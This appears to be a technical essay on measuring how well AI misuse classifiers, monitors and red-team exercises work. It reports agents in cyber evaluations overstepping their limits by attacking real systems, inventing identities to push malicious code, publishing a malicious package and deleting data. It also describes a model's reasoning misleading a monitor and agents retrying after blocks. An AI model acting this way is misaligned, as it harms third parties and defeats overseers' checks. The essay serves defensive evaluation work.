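This is good evidence that keeping track of earlier requests helps a monitor detect misuse, and that the monitor needn't be expensive. But the monitor received the subtasks in order, as one conversation. A developer whose users can open new sessions and accounts first has to work out which requests belong together, and the 93% figure doesn't measure how well that can be done.

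*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of separate requests. It assumes a user who sends many independent queries, none of which looks harmful, and combines the answers elsewhere. The researchers built a pipeline for generating such tests and used it to make two datasets of questions that frontier models consistently refuse and weaker open models can't answer. If a weak model could answer the questions unaided, success would not be evidence that the stronger model had helped. Brown and colleagues found that splitting a task into separate queries gave covert users real help, and they propose defences that keep state across requests.

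The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested on split projects also read the whole conversation, so their high scores don't measure how much worse a monitor performs when it sees only one exchange or one of several sessions.

### Why privacy rules matter so much here

All of these methods need some record of past activity, but some customers pay for zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of their prompts and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because of their duties to their own clients. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the developer can't compare that exchange with later ones. The developer could in principle keep a sequential score, since it is one number and contains no text, but a second model would have no stored text to read when the score got high.

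Anthropic decided that zero data retention was too risky for its strongest models. From 9 June 2026, it required 30 days' retention for Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable 5, even for organisations with existing zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that espionage and data extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. It also mentions jailbreaking in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Staff could read retained conversations only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

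Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had expected the policy to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI agreed on the need for context over time but said it could get that context without access to sensitive customer data. Both companies therefore accepted that a monitor needs records, but they disagreed about who should hold them.

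Anthropic has since moved much closer to OpenAI's position. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and it gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. For customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, that exemption ends on 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. After that, Amazon will retain all traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Until that date, an eligible customer who hasn't switched on EFS has no stored history for a monitor to examine, so s in the coverage formula is zero for cross-session monitoring of that customer, however good the monitor is.

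The September threat report doesn't settle the argument for retention either. Apart from one case of copying, all the misuse in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic applies the 30-day rule only to Mythos-class models. Abdullahi writes that Anthropic pointed to the 50-organisation case when it opened the EFS beta. That case shows that split operations exist and that Anthropic can find some of them, but it can't show that EFS would have found this one sooner.

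### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Put together, the published accounts describe this sequence:

1. The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so two customers with EFS may have different arrangements.
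2. An employee or agent sends a request. The usual real-time classifiers still check it.
3. The system writes an encrypted safety record to the customer's storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly.
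4. The records stay there for 30 days. Anthropic software, run by the cloud provider, carries out what Metz calls "occasional 15-minute scans".
5. The software examines a rolling window of traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts. These include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that go beyond what the user intended.
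6. If it finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case, which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The customer can feed these alerts into its existing security software.
7. The customer's security team investigates, decides what to do and reports back. Anthropic also receives an alert, but has no access to the conversations.

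Step 7 is harder than it sounds. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews the flagged transcripts, whereas Exame reports that staff can't read the stored records directly. Both can be true if the team uses the IDs to find the conversations in the customer's own logs. A customer that keeps no such logs might receive an alert it can't investigate, so it should check that it can trace a test alert to the conversations behind it before relying on the system.

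Sending alerts to the customer makes most sense when the customer is the victim, for example when someone has stolen an employee's credentials. It gives much less protection if the people who receive the alerts are involved in the misuse. Anthropic would then know the category of the alert but couldn't read the evidence. Separate storage could also hide a project split between two companies' accounts. Anthropic may be able to compare alerts from both accounts, but there won't be any if neither half of the project is suspicious enough to trigger one.

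The beta's coverage is also limited. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, it applies to requests through the Messages API, the standard interface for sending prompts to Claude. It doesn't automatically extend to data that other features store, such as uploaded files, batch results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Split projects can easily involve all of these, so a tester should check whether the scan still detects a project when part of it is in an uploaded file.

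### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction on its own, while its Private Safety Processing system looks for patterns across related interactions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes an example in which several chats each look like ordinary research but together suggest that someone is attempting a cyberattack.

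The content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under keys that only the customer holds. When the automated system identifies a risk, the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can then act, for instance by restricting access. A customer who disagrees can share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

This lets OpenAI act against a customer who ignores alerts, but OpenAI must do so without seeing the evidence. If the monitor is wrong, an honest customer must either give up some privacy or accept the decision. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, lists appeals among the challenges of such systems, along with incidents and software updates.

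OpenAI's developer documentation also describes "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", under which OpenAI stores encrypted logs and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review under this policy. Sampling individual requests is a poor way to detect a task split across several of them. If the system kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, it would retain two or more parts of a project split into seven such requests only about 15% of the time. A larger sample, or one that keeps all the requests from a selected account, would do better.

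OpenAI's documentation lists real-time voice and image generation as eligible for zero retention but not for this form of Private Safety Processing. Axios reported that the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, to which zero retention never applied.

Neither company's announcement gives a recall, a false-positive rate or a typical delay before detection. The endorsements in Anthropic's announcement, from customers such as Wells Fargo and Stripe, are about who controls the data and are not evidence that the monitor finds split projects. They are good evidence that regulated companies will accept the arrangement, which matters because the monitor can only detect misuse if customers switch it on.

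### Planting split projects in ordinary traffic

A developer, or a customer working with one, could measure this by hiding test projects in realistic traffic:

1. Write projects of about ten parts and mark the last part at which a block would still prevent the harm. Run each part separately through the ordinary classifier and replace any part that it flags. Otherwise the test will give the monitor credit for catches that need no memory.
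2. Spread the parts among recorded or simulated work by many users. Include legitimate teams whose work resembles the projects, such as security consultants, because they are the likeliest source of false alarms.
3. Repeat each project with different gaps between the parts, different numbers of accounts and different amounts of unrelated work in between.
4. Let every project run to the end, and record when each part finished, when the monitor flagged it and when somebody acted.

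The table shows invented results for 50 projects of ten parts, as the number stopped before it was too late.

| Time between parts | One account | Three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| One day | 41 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| One week | 22 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The monitor does best at one part a day. At one a minute, an agent finishes the project before the next scan. At one a week, the project takes nine weeks, and a 30-day record never contains more than five of its ten parts. A test that used only daily gaps and a single account would report 82% and miss both weaknesses. (With 50 projects, even the 82% could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%.)

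The delay before anyone acts is

delay = wait for the next scan + time to scan + time to review + time to suspend access.

Suppose scans start every six hours and take 15 minutes, a security team needs two hours to review an alert, and suspending the account takes another 15 minutes. Activity waits three hours on average for the next scan, so the average delay is 3 + 0.25 + 2 + 0.25 = 5.5 hours, and much longer if the alert arrives when the team is off duty. The real figures for EFS may be better or worse, since "occasional" doesn't specify an interval. If the delay is several hours, an agent that needs forty minutes will finish before the account is suspended, though the monitor can still interrupt a campaign that lasts weeks.

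Testers should also measure how much of each project the user had completed before the classifier flagged it. They can count the completed parts, but one hard part may matter more than eight easy ones. A better test is to give everything the user had obtained by then to a weaker model or a person of ordinary skill, in a closed environment, and see whether they can finish the project. If they usually can, the flag came too late, even if two parts were missing.

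If the monitor judges groups of sessions over 30 days, testers should measure false alarms as the share of legitimate groups it flags in that period. They should also count how often the system puts unrelated people in the same group.

A developer can test a live system by using a harmless task in place of real misuse. The developer temporarily adds a rule that prohibits, say, planning a surprise party, and volunteers then plan one over several sessions and accounts. This tests whether the system stores the records, links them and delivers the alert to someone who responds, without anyone producing dangerous material. Testing whether the monitor recognises a real attack still requires harmful projects in a closed environment.

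## Testing against people who try to defeat the classifier

The split projects in such a test follow a script, but a real user can respond to a block by changing the request and trying again. A fixed test set can't measure how well a classifier catches these revised requests, because its attacks don't change after a block. Developers also train against the attacks they know about, so over time the set comes to consist mostly of attacks that no longer work.

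Sharma and colleagues tested an improved version of Anthropic's first classifiers on thousands of prepared jailbreak attempts, and no single way of transforming the prompts got answers to all ten forbidden questions. They took this to suggest that the classifiers would also resist universal jailbreaks. The following month, Anthropic held a week-long public demo of the technique, and one team found a universal jailbreak.

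Old attacks can also make a classifier look more effective than it is, because many of them never worked. When Sharma and colleagues reused a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, only about 16% got harmful answers from a model with no safety training and no classifiers. With safety training and both classifiers, 0.5% did. A developer could truthfully report that 99.5% of these attacks failed, but about 84% would have failed without any protection. Of the attacks that could work, roughly 3% still got through.

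CAISI measured how much more often agent hijacking succeeds when the attacks are adapted to the target model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they weren't designed for.

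Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate across five hijacking tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. If the attempts were independent, even an attack with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 attempts 93% of the time. The average of 80% therefore suggests that some attacks had almost no chance however often CAISI repeated them. CAISI was testing hijacking, not a misuse classifier, so the percentages don't carry over, but someone testing a classifier who tries each known attack only once may also measure a success rate far below what a persistent person would achieve.

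### Specifying the exercise

A red-team exercise measures how much effort certain people need to defeat a system under certain conditions, so the result means little without those conditions. For the invented coding agent from earlier, a specification might read:

Eight professional penetration testers who didn't help build the classifier each spend 80 hours attacking version 4.2 at threshold 0.7 through the customer API. They know how the system works but can't see its scores. They see every block immediately, and a grader tells them within a day which attempts succeeded. Repeated blocks don't lead to suspension. Each tester earns a normal professional fee, plus $50,000 for a single method that works on all ten target tasks. A task counts as a success if the agent copies a marked file from a closed test server, without the owner's permission, before the classifier blocks anything.

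Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, an average of about $20 an hour. Many skilled professionals would find better-paid work, while a government or a criminal group could fund months of full-time effort. The rules for earning rewards also determine what testers look for. In the first exercise, an answer earned its full reward once it had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so testers had no financial reason to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues later added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of that detail and shifted rewards from narrow attacks to universal ones.

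Feedback can make an exercise easier than a real attack. In the public demo, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. The demo also left the classifiers unchanged for a week, whereas in normal operation Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and fix any weakness it discovers. But real attackers aren't limited to a week.

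The choice of target tasks also affects the result. In the first exercise, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A developer who chose only questions like the hardest one would get a much better result from the same classifier. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

### Grading the answers

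Testers tried to get answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past both generations of Constitutional Classifiers, and both research teams graded the answers the same way. A model without safeguards first answered each question. Language models turned its answers into a list of key points and checked how many of them appeared in the answer the tester obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

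This method can count a poor answer as a success. In the first exercise, the most successful testers mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifier, for example by getting very long answers that mentioned many of the key points. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted.

The grader can also miss a success. The demo's grader, which was Claude, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Anthropic estimated that a rerun would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the submissions of two people who had narrowly failed to finish. This was a sensible check, because a single error in grading their submissions could change the headline result.

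Some attacks get past a classifier but make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Under two different attacks, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Testers should therefore check that an answer is correct as well as prohibited. Because the two attacks reduced accuracy by such different amounts, a developer also can't assume every successful jailbreak will leave the model too impaired to be dangerous.

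### What the testers found

| | Prototype, private bounty | Public demo, February 2025 | Final system of Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 participants | Bounty participants |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Target questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Highest reward | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case | None |

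Sharma and colleagues estimated the 4,720 hours from usage logs and testers' own reports, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. One of the 113 reports, which initially looked like a universal jailbreak, depended on the implementation error described earlier rather than on a weakness in the classifiers. The prototype was too strict to be practical, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

The demo probably used a less strict version, since Anthropic had greatly reduced refusals by then, but the announcement gives no refusal rate for the demo. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. HackerOne ran the bounty, and its *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes separate prizes for passing with several jailbreaks and with a single one. One team qualified for the single-jailbreak prize. Another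 participant's method came close, but needed to be given parts of an answer to pass the last question.

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers attacked the four systems compared earlier. They found four methods of getting answers to all eight questions against the older pair of classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system, where the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

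Cunningham and colleagues note that the fastest discovery took longer on the final system than on any other. This comparison is weak because the older pair had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities and the final system had one. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the two systems are equally hard to break.

### The narrow meaning of "no universal jailbreak"

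In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. In this exercise, a universal jailbreak was a single method that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define it as a method that works on a majority of the target questions. Testers did find one by that definition, because they found a high-risk vulnerability, which gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions.

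Some attacks on the prototype partly succeeded. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Each question was answered in at least four reports, so testers who pooled their methods could have obtained all ten answers at that level. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report contained more than five, and no tester obtained more than six across all their reports.

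It still makes sense to focus on universal jailbreaks, because a person without expertise needs reliable help with many steps and can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent and equally difficult. Someone who can switch methods when one fails, or find a missing step elsewhere, would do better.

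### Reading a null result

Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, for example, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. Zero successes therefore never show that the rate is zero.

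The upper bound on the success rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. It would be 0.0015% if each of the 198,000 attempts on the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system were an independent try at a universal jailbreak. Hours of work are a more meaningful unit, because a tester may send thousands of related messages while developing one method. If discoveries occurred at a constant rate, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours would be compatible with a rate of one per 580 hours, which a team of four could work in under a month.

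For the prototype, the equivalent bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce two or three on average, so the one found in the demo is consistent with the earlier null result, even without accounting for the change in strictness.

Attempts by the same person also tend to fail together. If ten testers make 100 attempts each, 3/n gives a bound of 0.3%. But if the results of each tester's attempts have a correlation of 0.2, the formula used earlier for versions of the same task gives only 48 effective attempts and a bound of about 6%. The testers also share a recruitment process, a deadline and a willingness to follow the rules, so they are not the random sample of future attackers that even the 6% bound assumes.

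Results can depend heavily on who attacks the system, as a footnote in Constitutional Classifiers++ shows. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage cascade, the system before the final one, without finding a jailbreak that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report comparable expert testing of the final system, so its better result may partly reflect who attacked it.

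Failed attacks can also set a lower bound on the cost of a successful one. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. Where random search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI calculated a statistical lower bound on the average cost of finding one. As an invented example, if 1,000 independent attempts at $2 each all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, so a success would cost at least about $670 on average. This bound applies only to random search, since an expert who learns from each failure may succeed much more cheaply.

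A low success rate per attacker offers less protection when many people try. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of defeating the classifier, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can share the method with everyone.

### What outside testers found on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards much more quickly, with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem. The institute therefore couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, as The Decoder also reported.

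The six-hour result shows that a skilled team can defeat a commercial system in less than a working day, which a buyer who sees a large total of bounty hours might think impossible. It doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were hundreds of times weaker than Anthropic's, because the institute's testers were experts, the subject was hacking instead of weapons, and the exercises used different target questions and grading.

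Other external testers attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, including in longer agent runs. OpenAI says the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns. In biology testing, experts got past the model's own refusals with sustained effort, but a classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This is useful evidence that the classifier added protection, though it covers only the jailbreaks these testers found.

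SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, examined the same model's biological abilities with the content filters switched off, so its involvement is not an endorsement of the classifiers.

OpenAI relied more on automated attacks for the next model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 GPU hours spent searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 GPUs running for a year. The search found some, since OpenAI later said it had improved the safeguards' coverage of them. GPU hours measure the size of a search, but they can't be converted into hours of human effort. An automated search can try far more variations than people can, but it may miss an approach that its designers didn't anticipate.

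OpenAI tested whether earlier jailbreaks still worked on Astra and ran new rounds of automated attacks. It says Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. OpenAI credits this improvement, like Astra's higher refusal rate, to the model's training rather than the classifiers.

### Chat answers or completed tasks

The exercises in which people tried to defeat Constitutional Classifiers measured answers to preset questions in a chat. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open how robust the classifiers are in other settings. The institute's test of GPT-5.5 was closer to agent use, but the published result is only that the model produced prohibited content, which could be a plan, a single harmful command or a completed break-in.

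An exercise for agents should count completed tasks in a closed environment, as in the example specification. The attackers' success rate may be lower than in a chat test, because the classifier has another chance to catch the jailbreak at each step. Mistakes caused by the jailbreak could also accumulate until the task fails.

A user can restart a blocked run or continue from files the agent has already produced. A test that ends at the first block will miss this, so it is better to let testers resume the work within the allotted time, and to record both the furthest stage the agent reached and whether the harm occurred. It is also important to report each target task separately, because preventing ten minor harms doesn't make up for allowing a serious one. CAISI makes a similar point about its hijacking tests, where attacks succeeded often on some of the most damaging tasks and rarely on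 others.

### Bounties, repairs and retests

A bounty can continue after a red-team exercise ends. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased classifier system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to its support page, Anthropic also has an ongoing programme that gives accepted participants free access to a model for testing and lets them report jailbreaks at any time. OpenAI launched a similar bounty for GPT-5.5, focused on biology and open to selected researchers.

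Bounties are a good way to find weaknesses but a poor way to measure how rare they are. Unless participants record their time, nobody knows how much effort went into a month without reports. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also keep it or sell it instead of reporting it.

Once a tester reports a jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it, repair the system and test it again. OpenAI describes this cycle for GPT-5.6. A thorough retest would have five parts:

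1. Confirm that the test system has the same classifier version, threshold and settings as the product. Otherwise, the retest may fail for the same reason as the institute's.
2. Repeat the original attack many times. An attack that still works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 35% of tests.
3. Give the original testers time to adapt their method, since they know the weakness best.
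4. Ask new testers to start from scratch, because the repair may have created a different weakness.
5. Run legitimate tasks through the repaired system and count the false alarms.

A developer in a hurry to close a gap can easily neglect the last part. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can cause friction for legitimate users.

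## Checking whether a classifier would have stopped a particular behaviour

Red-teaming estimates how hard a classifier is to defeat in general, but after an incident people usually want to know whether the classifier would have stopped a particular agent from doing a particular thing. This question came up repeatedly in summer 2026, when developers and testers disclosed that AI agents had attacked real systems during cyber evaluations that ran without classifiers.

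### The summer 2026 incidents

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

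Anthropic published an assessment of four of its own incidents in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
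- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted records. It made this mistake in four separate runs.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into an unrelated system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable in January. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

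These are mostly cases of overreach, since the testers had asked the agents to hack but not to attack strangers. The agents ran without classifiers, so nothing blocked them automatically, but this doesn't show that the classifiers would have blocked them. AISI rightly points out that the public can't buy the models in this configuration, but how much that protects anyone depends on how well the classifiers block such attacks when they are on.

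### Replaying a recorded run

Replay means running a recorded trajectory through a classifier to see whether and when it would have blocked. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Recover the complete trajectory, including the system prompt, every tool result and the time of each step.
2. Fix the classifier's version and threshold. The version in use on the day shows whether the product could have prevented the incident, and the current version shows whether it would stop a repeat.
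3. Rebuild exactly what the classifier would have seen at each step, with the same omissions and truncation as in production.
4. Score each prefix in order. A prefix is the trajectory up to a given step, with nothing after it.
5. Mark the first prefix that reaches the threshold. This is the first block.
6. Mark the first harmful effect, using a definition written down before the scoring starts, and compare its position with that of the first block.
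7. Repeat all this with legitimate runs as controls.

If x₁ to x_k are the first k steps, f is the classifier (including whatever its input leaves out) and θ is the threshold, the first block comes at

b = the smallest k for which f(x₁, …, x_k) ≥ θ.

Let h be the first step with a harmful effect. If the software holds each tool call until the verdict arrives, the classifier prevents the harm when b ≤ h. If the software runs the call while the classifier is still working, the classifier prevents the harm only if b < h and the verdict on step b arrives before step h runs.

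Scoring prefixes of the record tests a classifier only on what it would have seen at each point. An agent that has stolen a database often says so in its final message. A classifier that reads the whole record can flag that message, but in production the message would have arrived after the theft.

A log can also contain more than the classifier would have received during the run. When a long run exceeds the model's context window, the software replaces older material with a summary. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run, which lasted 1,881 actions. A tester who replays the full log would give the classifier details that the summary may have dropped. For an activation probe, the tester also has to run the text through the guarded model again, with the same context the model had at each step of the original run.

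Whether a block would have come in time can depend on which action counts as the harm. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30, began trying to register email accounts at about action 85, and published its malicious package at around action 1,400. A block at action 500 would have prevented the publication but come too late to prevent the attempts to register accounts. There was far less time to block Opus 4.7, which found the real company at action 1,816 and was downloading every user's email address by action 1,841.

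### Twenty invented trajectories

Suppose a tester replays 20 harmful trajectories through a classifier and gets these results:

| Result | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| First block before the first harmful effect | 14 |
| First block after it | 3 |
| No block | 3 |

The classifier detects the behaviour in 17 of 20 trajectories (85%) and prevents it in 14 (70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%). Twenty trajectories are therefore too few to distinguish a classifier that stops half of such runs from one that stops five in six.

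The interval is also accurate only if the trajectories are independent, and those recorded from incidents often aren't. The four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company for the same reason, so a classifier would probably treat them alike. If the 20 trajectories came from five incidents with four runs each, and results within an incident had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as eight independent trajectories. The interval would then run from roughly 37% to 90%.

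To see what the classifier is reacting to, suppose the tester also replays 20 legitimate runs with similar subjects, tools and lengths as controls. If the classifier blocks one of them, the 70% probably reflects some ability to recognise harm. If it blocks 13, it is mostly reacting to the subject, and it would have stopped the harmful runs by blocking most runs of that type.

### What Anthropic's replay found

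Anthropic has published a real replay, in which it ran several monitors on the first three incidents but not on the one from January. None of these monitors was running when the incidents happened.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, with the instructions | Flagged within 7,000 tokens | Flagged within 7,000 tokens | Flagged within 7,000 tokens |
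| Cyber classifiers, scores on actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Review after the run | About 1% of actions flagged | Run flagged | About 50% of attack actions flagged |

Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers that guard Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and each flagged all three transcripts almost at once. Anthropic thinks the instructions for a hacking exercise, which are in the first 7,000 tokens, probably triggered the flags, so the classifiers would probably have prevented the incidents by stopping the exercise itself.

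That is useful protection against a customer who openly asks for the same thing. It isn't evidence that the classifiers can tell an attack on a practice target from an attack on a stranger's system, because they would presumably have blocked the exercise even if the agent had stayed within its limits. This is why Anthropic leaves them off during cyber evaluations.

The scores on actions are more informative, since a real attacker is unlikely to begin by announcing an attack. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, so an attacker would struggle to complete runs of this length. However, many of the flags came before the models reached the public internet, while they were attacking authorised targets. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the instructions were still in the model's context when it calculated these scores. If they were, the activations at later steps could carry information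 from the instructions, and the test would not have fully separated the instructions from the actions. Replaying ordinary coding sessions of similar length would show how unusual it is for a classifier to flag 40% of turns, but Anthropic reports no such controls.

Auto mode denied only 7% of the internal model's actions, perhaps because the run looked like a normal hacking exercise and Anthropic had told the classifier not to block intended exercise activity. These percentages don't directly measure prevention, because a classifier could block the break-in while denying 7% of actions or miss it while denying 66%. It would be much more useful to know at which step the classifier first denied an action and whether it denied each harmful one.

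A replay should also apply every rule the product has, including auto mode's limits on denials. Anthropic's discussion of the replay mentions only the limit of three in a row, but there is another limit of twenty in total. If the denials were spread evenly over the internal model's 1,329 actions, the model would have reached that limit at about action 286, long before it began breaking into its neighbours at around action 772. However, the denials may well have come later, in clusters.

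In the review after the Mythos 5 run, the monitor's input strongly affected what it flagged. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that the internet was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the internal model, removing the reasoning could have caused the monitor to miss the run, which it probably caught only because the model had noticed the harm and described it.

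Anthropic also reports that the real-time classifier it built in response to the incidents reliably catches these behaviours. This is a good check that the classifier closed a known gap, but weak evidence that it would catch the next incident.

The other organisations have published less. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it gave no method or figures for the retrospective testing behind its claim about the Hugging Face incident. Neither AISI's incident report nor OpenAI's (2026) account of the same evaluation includes classifier results for the ten runs. Production classifiers might well have blocked the whole exercise at the start, as happened in Anthropic's replay. Scoring the messages to the maintainer separately would be more informative, because a cyber classifier may not flag a polite request to approve some code.

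### What would have happened after the block

The main weakness of replay is that a recording is valid only up to the first block. If the classifier had denied step 12, the agent or the user would have done something different at step 13, so the recorded steps from 13 onwards no longer show what would have happened. The agent might have given up, tried a small variation or found a route that the classifier doesn't recognise. Even if the block had ended the session, the user could have started another one.

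The 14 successes and three late blocks in the example are therefore only provisional. The late blocks might have prevented further harm. For instance, an agent that has downloaded a customer list may be about to delete it.

A block can also change other runs. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. If a classifier had stopped the first agent early enough, some of the later actions might not have been possible. Replaying each run separately would miss this benefit.

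One remedy is to resume from the blocked step in a simulation. The tester restores the agent's context and environment, inserts the exact message that the product would have sent, and lets the agent continue. Because agents don't behave the same way every time, the tester has to do this repeatedly for each trajectory. The corrected figure is

prevention = share blocked in time × (1 − share of resumed runs that still reach the harm).

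If the tester resumed each of the 14 blocked runs ten times and 35 of the 140 continuations still ended in harm, the prevention rate would fall from 70% to about 53% (0.70 × 0.75).

Anthropic ran a limited version of this check with auto mode, and its models responded differently to being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company and went back to looking around, while the internal model rarely persisted. Anthropic saw only simple workarounds from Mythos 5 and believes auto mode would have broadly stopped it, but says it didn't test enough to know how often a workaround would succeed.

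The simulation has to run for more than one step, as another of Anthropic's experiments suggests. The researchers inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript that only the named systems were in scope, then measured how often the model stopped:

| Model turns between the reminder and the test | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

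Unlike a reminder, a denial blocks the action, but both are messages in the agent's context, so the effect of a denial could fade in the same way. A tester who looked only at the next action might conclude that the agent had given up when it was about to try again.

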